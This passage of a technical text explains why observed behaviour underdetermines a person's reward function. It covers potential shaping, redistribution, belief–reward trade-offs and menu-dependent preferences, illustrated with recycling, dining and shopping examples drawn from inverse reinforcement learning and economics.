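The v terms in the formula are a case of *potential shaping*, which Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described in 1999. Potential shaping lets a designer add bonuses to a reward function, as hints to a learning agent, without changing the best policy. The designer gives each environment state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′.

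Suppose an environment has two states, A and B, and an agent can stay or switch at every step. Let γ = 0.9, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10.

| Move | Calculation | Added reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0.9 × 0 − 0 | 0 |
| A to B | 0.9 × 10 − 0 | 9 |
| B to A | 0.9 × 0 − 10 | −10 |
| B to B | 0.9 × 10 − 10 | −1 |

An agent that goes from A to B and back earns 9 and then loses 10 one step later. Discounting reduces that loss to 9, so the loop nets zero. Moving to B and staying there also nets zero, because the agent earns 9 and then loses 1 at every later step, for a discounted total loss of 9.

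The same cancellation happens on any path. Each step adds γΦ for the environment state it ends in, and the next step subtracts Φ for that same state, discounted by γ. Only −Φ for the starting state is left, which is 0 for an agent that starts in A and −10 for one that starts in B, whatever the agent does next. Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so it doesn't change how those actions compare.

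A shaped reward function can still look very different from the original. Suppose the agent's true reward is 1 for every step that ends in A and 0 for every step that ends in B, so its best policy is to go to A and stay there. After shaping, an agent in A earns 1 for staying and 9 for leaving, so a reader of the function would probably think the agent prefers B. But the total discounted reward is still 10 for staying in A forever and 9 for going to B and straight back.

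### Redistribution over next environment states

The robot on the slippery floor was an example of another kind of ambiguity. Going right had the same average reward under both functions, but they divided that average differently among the squares where the robot might land. Skalse and colleagues call this *S′-redistribution*. Two reward functions R₁ and R₂ differ by redistribution when, for every environment state and action,

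$$\sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,R_1(s,a,s') = \sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,R_2(s,a,s').$$

The reward for a transition that never happens can be anything, since it has a weight of zero.

In the kitchen, the sensible reward function averages 0.9 for sorting and 0.1 for mixing, which are also the chances that each gets the packaging recycled. A function that gives 0 for recycling, 9 for landfill after sorting and 1/9 for landfill after mixing has the same averages, since 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 and 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.1. A woman with this second function knows where her rubbish is likely to go, but she wants it in landfill and sorts it every night in the hope that a rare mistake at the depot will send it there.

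Redistribution is impossible if the reward function can't depend on the next environment state, because there is then nothing to redistribute over. Many researchers, including Cao's group, write rewards this way. Skalse and colleagues point out that inferring a reward of this form amounts to assuming that the person doesn't care which result her action has. The woman in the kitchen does care, and although such a function can give her 0.9 for sorting and 0.1 for mixing, it will still give 0.9 for sorting after the council has swapped the containers. To avoid this, the modeller would have to include where the last bag went in the next environment state, and reward her for being in that state.

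### What each behavioural model leaves open

For each of the standard models, the table gives the full set of changes to a reward function that leave behaviour unchanged, as Skalse and colleagues prove. The results apply when the observer knows the whole policy, the transition function, the discount factor and β.

| Assumed behaviour | Changes that leave behaviour the same | Same best policies in this environment? | Same ranking of all policies? |
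|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Any that keep the same actions optimal | Yes | Usually not |
| Boltzmann-rational | Shaping and redistribution | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum causal entropy | Shaping and redistribution | Yes | Yes |

For optimal behaviour, an onlooker can choose any new value Ψ(s) for each environment state. He then sets the rewards so that every optimal action achieves exactly that value and every other action falls short:

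$$\sum_{s'} \tau(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma \Psi(s')\bigr] \le \Psi(s),$$

with equality only for the optimal actions. They may fall short by any amount. This result needs the person to take every optimal action at least occasionally. The zero reward function then fails, because someone with no preference between sorting and mixing would sometimes mix.

Optimal behaviour doesn't reveal how bad the rejected options are. Suppose the woman could also tip her packaging into the street. If she always sorts it, nobody can tell whether she thinks the street is worse than the general bin. This makes no difference to a robot that finds the best policy, but Skalse and colleagues note that reinforcement learning often isn't guaranteed to find it. A robot that doesn't find it may need to know which of the two she thinks is worse. If her choices were noisy, she would reveal that she thinks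 the street is worse by using it less often than the general bin.

Skalse and Abate prove that two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when they differ by shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. Noisy behaviour rules out even the multiplication if β is known, since higher stakes mean fewer slips. If β is unknown, doubling the rewards and halving β gives the same behaviour, but this is harmless because it doesn't change the ranking. (Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner is a far worse case of not knowing the behavioural model.)

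Of the four rivals in the kitchen example, only the action-rewarding one appears in these sets. The context-split and menu-split rivals are possible only if the data have gaps, and the table assumes that the onlooker knows what she would do on the sixty-first evening and with a compost container in the room. He can't learn that from sixty evenings of film. Even with unlimited film, he sees only the situations she gets into, and Skalse and colleagues show that the reward for any transition she cannot reach is then completely unconstrained. If she acts optimally, the reward in places she could reach but never visits is almost unconstrained too. The sets in the table therefore show the least ambiguity an onlooker could face. The belief-compensated rival is missing because the table also assumes that her beliefs are true.

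### The same result in econometrics

Econometricians reached these conclusions first, through *dynamic discrete choice* models. John Rust used one to study when to replace bus engines. In his model, a manager weighs the cost of a new engine against the cost of running the old one for longer, and also considers temporary factors that don't appear in the records. She always chooses the best option given everything she knows, but her choices look partly random to someone who sees only the records.

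If the hidden considerations follow a Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped with a long right tail, the probabilities of her choices match the formula for maximum causal entropy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two models give the same action values and the same policy for any reward function, provided the scale of the hidden considerations matches β, so they predict the same data. They differ only in their explanation of the randomness. In the machine-learning version, the agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices random, but Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about keeping their choices random.

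The models are equivalent, so their identification problems are too. Rawat and Rust list several papers, including one by Rust in 1994, which show that a policy doesn't determine the reward function, beliefs and discount factor behind it. In 2002 Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved that if the beliefs and discount factor are known, any two reward functions that give the same choice probabilities differ by a potential term. Kang describes this as essentially the only ambiguity left. Cao and colleagues proved the corresponding theorem for IRL nearly two decades later, and acknowledge the resemblance. Economists usually remove this ambiguity with an anchor action.

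### If beliefs are unknown too

Rawat and Rust call *rational expectations*, the assumption that people's beliefs match the true transition probabilities, a strong assumption. Without it, there are far more unknowns. In a problem with two environment states and two actions, an observer has to infer four rewards, four transition probabilities and a discount factor from the two action frequencies given by the policy.

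In fact, he can attribute any beliefs at all to the person and find a reward function to match. Start with her actual action values Q and the values V of the environment states. Choose any transition function τ′, however absurd, and suppose that she believes it. Then give her the reward

$$R'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau'(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

To see how such a person would value action a, add the future she expects to the reward she gets now:

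$$R'(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \tau'(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s') = Q(s,a).$$

The two sums cancel, leaving Q. Since V depends only on Q, the value of each environment state is still V, so the values are all consistent. Only one system of values is consistent with a given reward function, set of beliefs and discount factor, so these are the values she would have. With the same Q, she behaves in the same way, whether she is optimal or Boltzmann-rational. The argument also works for maximum causal entropy, with that model's own versions of Q and V. The argument amounts to applying Cao and colleagues' theorem with the supposed beliefs in place of the true transition probabilities.

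Suppose a woman's kitchen is either clean or smelly each evening. If she empties the bin, the kitchen will be clean tomorrow, and if she leaves it, the kitchen will be smelly. A clean kitchen gives her a reward of 1 each evening, emptying the bin lowers her reward by 0.5, and γ is 0.9. Her best policy is to empty the bin every evening, which is worth 5 starting from a clean kitchen and 4 starting from a smelly one. A second onlooker thinks the woman expects a clean kitchen tomorrow with probability 1/2 whatever she does. She would then expect a future worth 0.9 × (5 + 4)/2 = 4.05 after either action, and he subtracts this from each Q.

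| Kitchen | Action | Value Q | Reward if she knows that emptying works | Reward if she thinks it makes no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Empty | 5.0 | 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Clean | Leave | 4.6 | 1.0 | 0.55 |
| Smelly | Empty | 4.0 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| Smelly | Leave | 3.6 | 0 | −0.45 |

On the first account, she dislikes emptying the bin but does it to keep the kitchen clean. On the second, she thinks it is pointless and does it because she enjoys it, by a margin of 0.4. She empties the bin equally often on both accounts, but offering to do it for her is a favour only on the first.

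Deriving the belief-compensated rival in the recycling example takes one more step. Where the last bag went doesn't affect the choices she faces tomorrow, so the future is worth the same to her after recycling as after landfill. Changing her beliefs therefore doesn't change the future part of the sum, and R′ is 0.9 for sorting and 0.1 for mixing under any τ′. If τ′ is the reverse of the truth, redistribution under those beliefs allows any rewards with these averages, including the rival's rewards of 1 for landfill and 0 for recycling.

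Conversely, an observer who knows the reward can learn about the agent's beliefs. Rawat and Rust cite a study of professional tennis players that treats the reward as known, with a server getting 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some further assumptions about the form of the beliefs, an observer can then infer from where players serve how likely they think each kind of serve is to win.

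### States of nature and environment states

For a single decision with no future, this is the same trade as the one between probability and utility. The value of an action is the sum of τ(s′ | s, a)R(s, a, s′) over the possible results. An onlooker can replace τ with any τ′ that gives each of those results a positive probability, and multiply each reward by τ/τ′, without changing this value. The second onlooker could think rain less likely and money more valuable in the rain for the same reason. Over many steps, beliefs also affect the expected value of the future, and the onlooker compensates by subtracting the sum in the formula for R′.

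The parallel is limited because people can influence environment states but not states of nature. The woman with the weather tickets assigns rain the same probability whichever ticket she holds, so one factor adjusts the value of money on rainy days for every ticket. In the kitchen, the chance of recycling depends on what she does. If she had the reversed beliefs, the factor for recycling would be 0.9/0.1 = 9 after sorting and 0.1/0.9 = 1/9 after mixing, so she would have to care 81 times as much about recycling when it followed sorting as when it followed mixing. In general, a reward function can compensate for arbitrary beliefs only if it can depend on the action. If the second onlooker in the smelly kitchen had to make the reward depend only on whether the kitchen was clean, he would predict that she didn't mind whether she emptied the bin, and her habits would show that he was wrong.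 The belief-compensated rival would still meet that requirement, because it assigns landfill the same value after either action.

Influence over the environment also makes some preferences easier to detect. The tickets can't show whether the woman likes rain, because no ticket makes rain more likely. But if she likes a clean kitchen, she has a reason to empty the bin, and this shows in her behaviour. An onlooker can add a bonus for some environment state to her reward function without changing the behaviour it predicts only by subtracting reward elsewhere. Potential shaping does this by making the added and subtracted rewards cancel on every path.

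Another difference is that a reward function varies with the environment state by design. Savage's theory gets a single probability function by adopting the convention that utility is state-independent. IRL can't use that convention to choose among its hypotheses, because a reward that was the same in every environment state would give an agent no reason to prefer one next state to another. IRL also has no axioms like P3 and P4, which at least rule out the cautious and ascetic versions of Mr. Smith.

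Sequential problems have the advantage that people see the results of their routine actions repeatedly, whereas Mrs. Smith has her operation only once. A woman who thought that emptying the bin had no effect on the smell would soon find out she was wrong, so rational expectations are a reasonable guess in her case. They are a less safe guess for recycling, because she never sees where the lorry takes it.

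### When the ambiguity does harm

Shaping and redistribution are harmless when a system uses the reward function under the conditions in which it was learned. Redistribution depends on the transition probabilities, so it can fail when those change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping preserves the best policies under any transition function, but shaping depends on the discount factor and can fail when that changes.

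In the earlier example, the agent earns 1 for each step ending in A. If Φ(B) is 1,000 instead of 10, entering B adds 900 and each further step there adds −100. These still cancel at γ = 0.9. But if a system maximises the same function with a discount factor of 0.89, the later losses total only about 809, so moving to B gains about 91, while staying in A is worth about 9. A system that discounts the future slightly more than the person it learned from will therefore leave A. Because behaviour puts no limit on the size of Φ, an even smaller difference in discounting could have the same effect.

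Small changes in the transition probabilities are just as dangerous. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever these probabilities change, redistribution can give an action any average reward in the new environment without changing its average in the old one. If the chance that sorted packaging gets recycled falls from 0.9 to 0.8, rewards of 6.8 for recycling and −52.2 for landfill give sorting the correct average of 0.9 before the change but −5 after it. Such rewards always exist because the onlooker has two averages to match and at least two rewards to adjust. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the functions rank policies the same way. After any change in the transition function, however slight, each set of equivalent reward functions contains two that are at distance 1 from each other.

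Shaping itself can fail under new transition probabilities if the reward function doesn't depend on the next environment state. Suppose that Φ(B) is 10 again and that, before the change, the action "go" always takes the agent from A to B. A modeller who assigns rewards to actions alone will credit the shaping bonus of 9 to "go". If someone then locks the door between A and B, "go" leaves the agent in A but still earns 9, so the agent will keep choosing it forever. If the modeller assigns rewards to transitions instead, a failed attempt is a move from A to A and earns no bonus. This is why Rawat and Rust, who assign rewards to actions, warn that shaped reward functions lead to different predictions once the transition probabilities change.

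Tran, Bui and Mai (2026), in *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice*, describe how this ambiguity matters in practice for road traffic. A reward function that reproduces the routes drivers take today may not predict what they will do after a toll is introduced or a road is closed. For example, it may assign reward to using the approach road to a bridge, when drivers only want to reach the other side. If the bridge closes, a planner using this reward function will expect drivers to keep taking the approach road.

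Some predictions are reliable despite the ambiguity, as Rawat and Rust also report. Suppose the council fines people for mixing their rubbish, and the onlooker knows how much the fine matters to the woman in units of her reward. If two reward functions differ only by shaping and redistribution, they still differ in the same way after the fine is added to both, so they give the same prediction of how often she will mix her rubbish from then on. For changes in the dynamics themselves, the usual remedy is to observe her in more than one environment.

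If her beliefs may be false, the guarantee can fail even in the original environment. It requires the robot to act on the same transition probabilities that the onlooker attributed to her. If he attributed false beliefs to her and the robot has accurate information, the robot uses the learned reward function with different transition probabilities from its first evening, even though the kitchen hasn't changed.

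## Preferences that depend on the menu

An onlooker who has watched the woman in the kitchen sort her packaging for sixty evenings would probably expect her to keep sorting if the council delivered a compost container. Under the menu-split rival, she would start mixing everything. The onlooker can rule out this rival by assuming that her preference between sorting and mixing doesn't depend on what other options she has. Economists usually assume this about everyone, but sensible people sometimes violate the assumption, for different reasons.

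### Property α

A *menu* is the set of options a person can choose from. Amartya Sen's *property α* requires that a person who picks an option from a menu still picks it when other options are removed. Someone who picks a pear from a bowl of apples, pears and plums should still pick a pear if the plums are removed.

Suppose she picks exactly one option from every possible menu. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002) recall in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* that property α then holds exactly when a single ranking explains all her choices. Her pick from the full menu ranks first, her pick from what remains ranks second, and so on. The highest-ranked option in any menu was therefore her pick from a set containing that whole menu, so by property α she picks it from the menu too.

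Requiring every choice to come from a single ranking is a strong requirement. With three options, there are three menus of two and one menu of three, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible patterns of choice. Only six of them come from a single ranking. With four options, only 24 of the 20,736 possible patterns do.

People's choices often fall outside the permitted patterns. Some people prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, so whichever option they pick from all three, they reject it in one of the pairs. Manzini and Mariotti, in *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (2007), cite an experiment in which 64% of subjects had at least one cycle of this kind among three alternatives. They also cite a study of gray jays in which every bird preferred one raisin 28 cm down a tube to two at 42 cm, and two at 42 cm to three at 56 cm, but none preferred one at 28 cm to three at 56 cm.

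### Four people who violate it

The oldest standard example comes from Luce and Raiffa (1957). A diner orders salmon when the menu offers salmon and steak, but orders steak when he finds that the restaurant also serves frog's legs. Sen's *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993) added two more. A dinner guest declines the last apple, but takes one if there are two. Someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if the acquaintance also offers cocaine.

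The fourth example is a shopper who considers only the first two packets of peanuts that catch her eye. She likes the dull packet best, then the plain one, then the flashy one, but she notices them in the opposite order. If the shop stocks only the dull and plain packets, she compares them and buys the dull one. If it adds the flashy packet, she compares only the flashy and plain packets and buys the plain one.

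| Person | Choice from two options | Choice after a third arrives | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner | Salmon, not steak | Steak | A kitchen that serves frog's legs can probably cook steak |
| Guest | Nothing, not the apple | An apple | It is no longer the last one |
| Visitor | Tea, not staying at home | Staying at home | The offer shows what sort of house it is |
| Shopper | Dull packet, not plain | Plain packet | The flashy packet uses up her attention |

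The diner and the visitor both learn something from the menu. In *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, Bossert and Suzumura (2008) describe the visitor as someone who prefers tea in a house without cocaine to staying at home, and staying at home to tea in a house with cocaine. Suppose these outcomes have utilities of 1, 0 and −2, and he initially thinks there is a 10% chance that his acquaintance uses cocaine. Accepting the invitation to tea then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7, which is better than staying at home, so he goes. If he is also offered cocaine, he becomes certain that his acquaintance uses it, and the expected utility of accepting tea falls to −2. The offer changes his beliefs about a state of nature but not his utilities.

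The guest follows a norm that refers to the menu. She learns nothing from the second apple, and would follow the norm even if she knew everything about the apples. The shopper doesn't consider everything on the shelf, and she has neither new information nor a norm to follow.

Someone who wants to help these people has to know which explanation is right. If the helper knows that the kitchen is good, he should order the diner a steak whether or not frog's legs are on the menu. He should point out the dull packet to the shopper, who will be glad to know about it. But he would embarrass the guest by putting the last apple on her plate.

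An onlooker can't tell the four people apart from their choices alone, because all four pick one option from a pair and switch to the other when a third becomes available. Sen concludes that the idea of consistency within choices alone is "essentially confused". Whether two choices conflict depends on the person's objectives, values or norms, which the onlooker has to learn about from something other than the choices.

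### Letting each menu have its own ranking

If a person's ranking can vary freely with the menu, no choices could count against any hypothesis. Whatever she picks, an onlooker can say that she ranks that option first on that menu. He also learns nothing about menus he hasn't observed. The menu-split rival depends on this freedom.

Kalai and colleagues therefore ask how few rankings can explain a person's choices, if each choice must be the best option on its menu according to at least one ranking. The diner needs two, one for restaurants that serve frog's legs and one for restaurants that don't.

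N − 1 rankings are always enough to explain a person's choices among N options, however erratic those choices are. The proof starts from any option b that she does not pick from the full menu. For every other option a, it uses a ranking with a first and b second. If she picks a from a menu, the ranking that starts with a explains the choice. If she picks b, the menu must lack some option x, because she does not pick b from the full menu. The ranking that starts with x then explains the choice, because b is its best available option.

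For the diner, let b be salmon. One ranking puts steak first, salmon second and frog's legs third, and the other reverses that order. The first explains why he orders steak from the full menu, and the second explains why he orders salmon when the restaurant has no frog's legs. The same two rankings would also explain any choices he made from the other two pairs, so with three options, a limit of two rankings rules out no pattern of choices.

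Kalai and colleagues prove that as the number of options, N, grows, the share of choice patterns that can be explained with fewer than N − 1 rankings shrinks towards zero. A limit on the number of rankings is therefore more informative when there are many options. For example, enough choices from different menus could disprove the claim that three rankings explain a person's choices among twenty dishes.

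However, the number of rankings needed to explain a person's choices is a poor guide to how sensible the person is. Explaining someone who politely takes the second-largest of N slices of cake requires log₂N rankings, rounded up, which is three for eight slices. Explaining a voter who always picks the median candidate on a left–right scale requires more than 40 rankings for 100 candidates, although his rule can be stated in one sentence. Kalai and colleagues call their approach crude and point out that the explanation of the diner is appealing partly because it is easy to say when each ranking applies.

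### Two criteria in a fixed order

Manzini and Mariotti keep the criteria the same for every menu. A person first eliminates any option that another available option beats on one criterion, then picks the best remaining option on a second criterion. An investor might discard portfolios that are much riskier than others on offer and choose the remaining one with the highest expected return.

This procedure can produce cycles. Suppose a commuter checks traffic first and length second. Route B has less traffic than route C, and she can't compare the traffic on any other pair. C is the shortest route, then A, then B. She takes A over B because A is shorter, B over C because B has less traffic, and C over A because C is shorter. When all three are open, she eliminates C because B has less traffic, then takes A because it is shorter than B.

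The procedure can't produce a "default route", one the commuter takes whenever it is one of two open routes but not when all three are open. If B wins against A and against C, then neither of them eliminates B on traffic, and B beats whichever of them remains when she compares lengths. So B must also win when all three are open. The same reasoning applies however many criteria she uses.

Manzini and Mariotti prove that a person's choices fit the two-stage model if and only if they satisfy two conditions. *Expansion* requires that if she picks an option from each of two menus, she also picks it from the combined menu. *Weak WARP*, a relaxed version of a standard axiom of revealed preference, limits how her choices can reverse. If she picks steak when the only other dish is fish, and still picks steak when the menu also has a large selection of pizzas, then she can't pick fish when it has only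 some of those pizzas.

Of the 24 patterns for three options, six come from a single ranking, six are cycles like the commuter's and twelve are default patterns. The two-stage model excludes the default patterns, and all four people in the table show one. The diner picks salmon over steak and over frog's legs, which he dislikes, yet he orders steak when all three are available. The guest takes nothing when either apple is the only one left, but takes one when both are there. The visitor would choose tea over cocaine, and the shopper would choose the dull packet over the flashy one if she saw only those two. The two-stage model therefore explains the cycles in the experiments but not the examples that made economists doubt property α.

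### Norms

Bossert and Suzumura write a norm as a list of forbidden pairs, each made up of a menu and an option that nobody may take from it. The guest's norm forbids taking the apple when the menu is "nothing or one apple", and allows any choice when there are two apples. A person then chooses the permitted option they rank highest, using a ranking that doesn't vary with the menu. The guest ranks apples above nothing on both menus.

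If the onlooker knows the norm, choices can refute this account. Suppose the guest takes an apple from a basket of two but takes nothing from a basket of three. The norm permits every option in both cases, so no single strict ranking fits both choices. In Bossert and Suzumura's general test, picking an option reveals that the person considers it at least as good as every other *permitted* option on that menu. If chains of such comparisons show that a permitted option is at least as good as all the other permitted options on a menu, that option must be among the person's choices from that menu.

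If the onlooker can choose the norm after seeing the choices, nothing can refute his account, because he can say that on each menu a norm forbids everything she didn't pick. Bossert and Suzumura place no restrictions on where norms come from, although they add that they don't consider every norm desirable. Yamamori (2013), in *Norm Based Rationalization and the uniqueness of External Norm*, asks when a person's choices are compatible with only one norm. A norm against everything she didn't pick always fits, so if only one norm fits, it must be that one, and it tells the onlooker nothing beyond what she chose.

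A specific norm is easier to refute. If we claim that someone never takes the largest slice unless another is equally large, we are wrong as soon as she takes a slice larger than all the others. But even a well-defined norm may apply to fewer cases than it seems to. Bossert and Suzumura consider a basket with one apple and one orange. A guest who prefers apples has no reason to take the orange out of politeness, because the others at the table may prefer oranges.

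### Frames and attention

Some influences on choice are irrelevant to how good the options are, such as the order of candidates on a ballot or which option a website has ticked in advance. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, call such an influence a *frame* and describe a choice as depending on both a menu A and a frame f. If nobody records the frames and the theory doesn't specify how they work, it fits any data, because an observer who sees a person pick different options from the same menu can invent a different frame to explain each choice.

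The theory becomes testable when the onlooker can observe the frames. In one version, the frame is the number of options a person considers. Like the shopper, she has an attention order, which determines what she considers, and a preference order, by which she chooses among the options she has considered. Salant and Rubinstein show that three conditions characterise her choices:

- If she picks a over b when she considers only one of them, she never picks b from a menu that includes a when she considers only one option.
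- If she picks a over b when she considers both, she never picks b from a menu that includes a when she considers everything.
- Adding an option that is harder to notice than anything already on the menu doesn't change her choice, as long as she considers the same number of options.

Violating any one of these conditions refutes the model. If all three hold, an observer can recover both orders. Her choice from a pair shows which option she notices first when she considers only one of them, and which she prefers when she considers both.

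If the onlooker sees only which packets she sometimes buys, and not how much she considered, he can't tell the order in which she notices the packets from the order in which she likes them. She sometimes buys the plain packet over the dull one if the plain one is either easier to notice or better liked. Swapping the two orders would therefore produce the same record. Salant and Rubinstein give this as a case in which a ranking fits the choices but mixes a person's preferences with her procedure, much as Mr. Smith's bets mix probability with utility.

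*Limited attention and models of choice* (2025) shows that one special case of limited attention, in which considering an option has a cost, explains exactly the same choices as a shortlisting procedure. Another special case, in which only the most salient items affect attention, matches a different existing model. A limited-attention model can therefore fit the data perfectly even if another mechanism produced the choices.

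### Choosing the menu itself

Choices from a menu can't show whether someone likes having that menu, just as the weather tickets couldn't show whether the woman likes rain. An onlooker can learn about this by watching the person choose between menus.

Suppose a diner has to book a restaurant tonight for tomorrow. One serves only fish, one serves only steak, and one serves both. She thinks she is equally likely to want either dish tomorrow, and a dish is worth 10 to her if she wants it and 4 if she doesn't. Each restaurant with one dish therefore has an expected value of 7, and the one with both has a value of 10. If she is willing to travel further for the longer menu, she reveals that she doesn't yet know what she will want, which we couldn't learn from watching her order a single dinner. David Kreps studied this preference for flexibility in 1979, and Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo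 Rustichini developed the theory further in 2001.

The onlooker still can't infer from her bookings alone how likely she is to fancy fish. Suppose instead that the chance is only 1/3, but that food is worth 3/2 as much to her on those evenings and 3/4 as much on the others. The three restaurants are still worth 7, 7 and 10. The onlooker can tell the two accounts apart if he also sees how often she orders each dish after booking the restaurant that serves both, since she would order fish on half of the evenings in the first account and on a third of them in the second. This assumes she predicts her own tastes correctly.

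People sometimes prefer a shorter menu, for instance to avoid temptation or regret. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) studies people who expect others to judge their decisions with hindsight. For example, a doctor can make an experimental treatment available alongside an established one and a standard one. Patients are equally likely to be type 1 or type 2. A test is equally likely to come back favourable or unfavourable, and the probability that the patient is type 1 is 0.6 after a favourable result and 0.4 after an unfavourable one.

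| Treatment | Utility for type 1 | Utility for type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 10 | 1 |
| Standard | 5 | 6 |
| Experimental | 14 | −2.5 |

Without the experimental treatment, the doctor gives the established one after a favourable result and the standard one otherwise, for an average of 6. With it, she gives the experimental treatment after a favourable result, and the average rises to 6.5. But someone who knew each patient's type could have averaged 8 from the short menu and 10 from the long one. Adding the experimental treatment widens the gap between her average and the best possible one from 2 to 3.5. If criticism in hindsight lowers her utility by K for each unit of this gap, the short menu gives her 6 − 2K and the long one 6.5 − 3.5K, so she prefers the short one whenever K is above 1/3.

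Her preferences over menus don't determine K. A doctor with K = 0.5 can rank every pair of menus the same way as a better-informed doctor with K = 1. In this example, the second doctor learns the patient's type for certain in a quarter of cases and has the same test result as the first in the rest. On average she achieves 6.5 from the short menu and 7.375 from the long one. Subtracting the gaps of 1.5 and 2.625 leaves 5 and 4.75, the same values as for the first doctor. Cheung and Wang prove that preferences over menus give only a minimum for K and for the quality of the doctor's information.

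Adding data on how often she chooses each treatment solves the problem. Once the menu is fixed, criticism doesn't affect which treatment looks best to her, so these frequencies depend only on her information and on how good the treatments are. For example, the second doctor would sometimes use a treatment worthwhile only for patients almost certainly of type 1, and the first never would. Cheung and Wang prove that the two kinds of data together determine K, provided the doctor prefers a shorter menu in at least one case. The proof assumes that the information she expects when she picks the menu is the information she later has.

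### Learners that are wrong about the menu

Inferring rewards from a person's choices requires knowing what else they could have chosen. Under Boltzmann rationality, the probability of choosing an option depends on the value of everything else on the menu, so a mistake about the menu changes the rewards inferred from the choice.

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging because it is the only one she notices. A robot assumes that she also considered a cheaper packet with more peanuts. Her purchase gives no evidence about her tastes, because she would have bought the only packet she noticed whatever they were. Suppose the robot is comparing the hypothesis that the flashy packet is worth 2 units more to her than the cheaper one with the hypothesis that it is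 worth 2 units less. At β = 1, it calculates that she would buy the flashy packet 88% of the time under the first hypothesis and 12% under the second. If she actually prefers the cheaper packet, one purchase therefore multiplies the odds in favor of the wrong hypothesis by about seven.

Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes in simulations on four 20 × 20 grids with patches of lava and a goal in one corner. A simulated person demonstrated the best route from her own menu, and a robot inferred her reward function while assuming a different menu. *Regret* is how much worse the robot then performed than it would have with the correct menu, so regret is negative if the mistake helped.

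| Best route overall | Robot's assumed menu | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| On both menus | Smaller than the person's | 0.04 |
| On both menus | Larger than the person's | −0.04 |
| On both menus | Partly overlaps with it | −0.001 |
| Only on the robot's | Larger than the person's | 0.228 |
| Only on the robot's | Partly overlaps with it | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row because the mistake usually didn't change the robot's behaviour. The first two figures cancel because, as the paper proves, swapping the person's menu with the robot's turns any loss into an equal gain if she would demonstrate the same route from either menu.

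The average in the last row is about as large as the reward for reaching the goal, and the worst case was 24.7. In such cases, the person may have only bad routes available and demonstrate the least bad one, which is the worst on the robot's menu. She appears to reject every shorter route with less lava, so the robot infers that she likes long routes and lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming a large menu, which makes the last row less likely. This wouldn't help with the peanuts, where the robot's mistake was to assume too large a menu. The shopper considered only one packet, which was the worst on the robot's menu, so the robot learned the opposite of the truth.

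An error about the menu makes the behavioural model wrong. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) analyses errors in the behavioural model in general and finds that even very mild ones can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function.

These errors can also make a person's preferences look menu-dependent when they aren't. The shopper who looks at two packets violates property α if the observer treats the whole shelf as her menu, but a single ranking explains her choices if he includes only the packets she looked at. A learner that treats the whole shelf as the menu, and whose reward class includes menu-dependent functions, can fit her purchases with a function in which flashy packets change her taste in peanuts.

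Asking a person which of two options she prefers avoids most of this uncertainty, because the question specifies the menu. But property α does not constrain choices from pairs alone, except to rule out cycles if it also applies to larger menus. A learner trained on such comparisons has no direct evidence about whether adding a third option would reverse the person's preferences.

### The compost container

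The sixty evenings can't test the rival hypothesis that the woman's preferences change with the menu, because she had the same menu on all of them. If she keeps sorting after the compost container arrives, that refutes the hypothesis, but the onlooker can replace it with one in which her preferences change when a fourth option arrives. The assumptions differ in whether they exclude the rival in advance, and in whether they also exclude the guest who leaves the last apple.

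| Assumption | Excludes the rival? | Excludes the guest? |
|---|---|---|
| Property α | Yes | Yes |
| At most two rankings | No | No |
| Two criteria in a fixed order | Only if she would sort rather than compost | Yes |
| Best permitted option, under any norm | No | No |
| Best permitted option, where the only norm is against taking the last apple | Yes | No |
| Best option by one ranking, with every option considered | Yes | Yes |

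The two-stage model excludes the guest with good manners but, oddly, allows the woman who stops recycling when someone gives her another container. If she would sort rather than compost when she had only those two options, sorting would be her default, and she would have to sort with all three available. But the rival gives both options a reward of zero when mixing is unavailable, so the onlooker can suppose that she would compost. Her choices then form a cycle, which the two-stage model allows.

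Applying the restriction to the woman's reward function instead of her choices would wrongly exclude less behaviour. The diner, the visitor and the shopper all violate property α, but a learner could explain the first two by their beliefs and the shopper by her attention, without a reward function that depends on the menu. Likewise, the woman might start mixing her rubbish because the new container came with a leaflet saying that the depot now separates it. She would still value recycling, but property α would wrongly exclude her behaviour.

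The disadvantage is that an assumption about her beliefs can then produce the rival's prediction. The onlooker can suppose that she values recycling but believes, for no reason, that mixing leads to recycling whenever there is a third container. To rule this out, he needs to restrict how menus can affect beliefs, as well as restricting rewards.

Unless the onlooker counts "taking the last apple" as a different outcome from "taking an apple", the guest remains a problem even with that restriction, because she really does care about the menu. If the woman would sort rather than compost, the guest's choices match exactly those that the rival predicts, with sorting in place of "nothing", mixing in place of one apple and composting in place of the other. Any condition that mentions only which options people pick from which menus must therefore exclude both the guest and the rival or allow both.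 To keep the guest and exclude the rival, an onlooker has to use what he knows about apples, manners and rubbish.

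## Redescribing outcomes, and which distinctions may count

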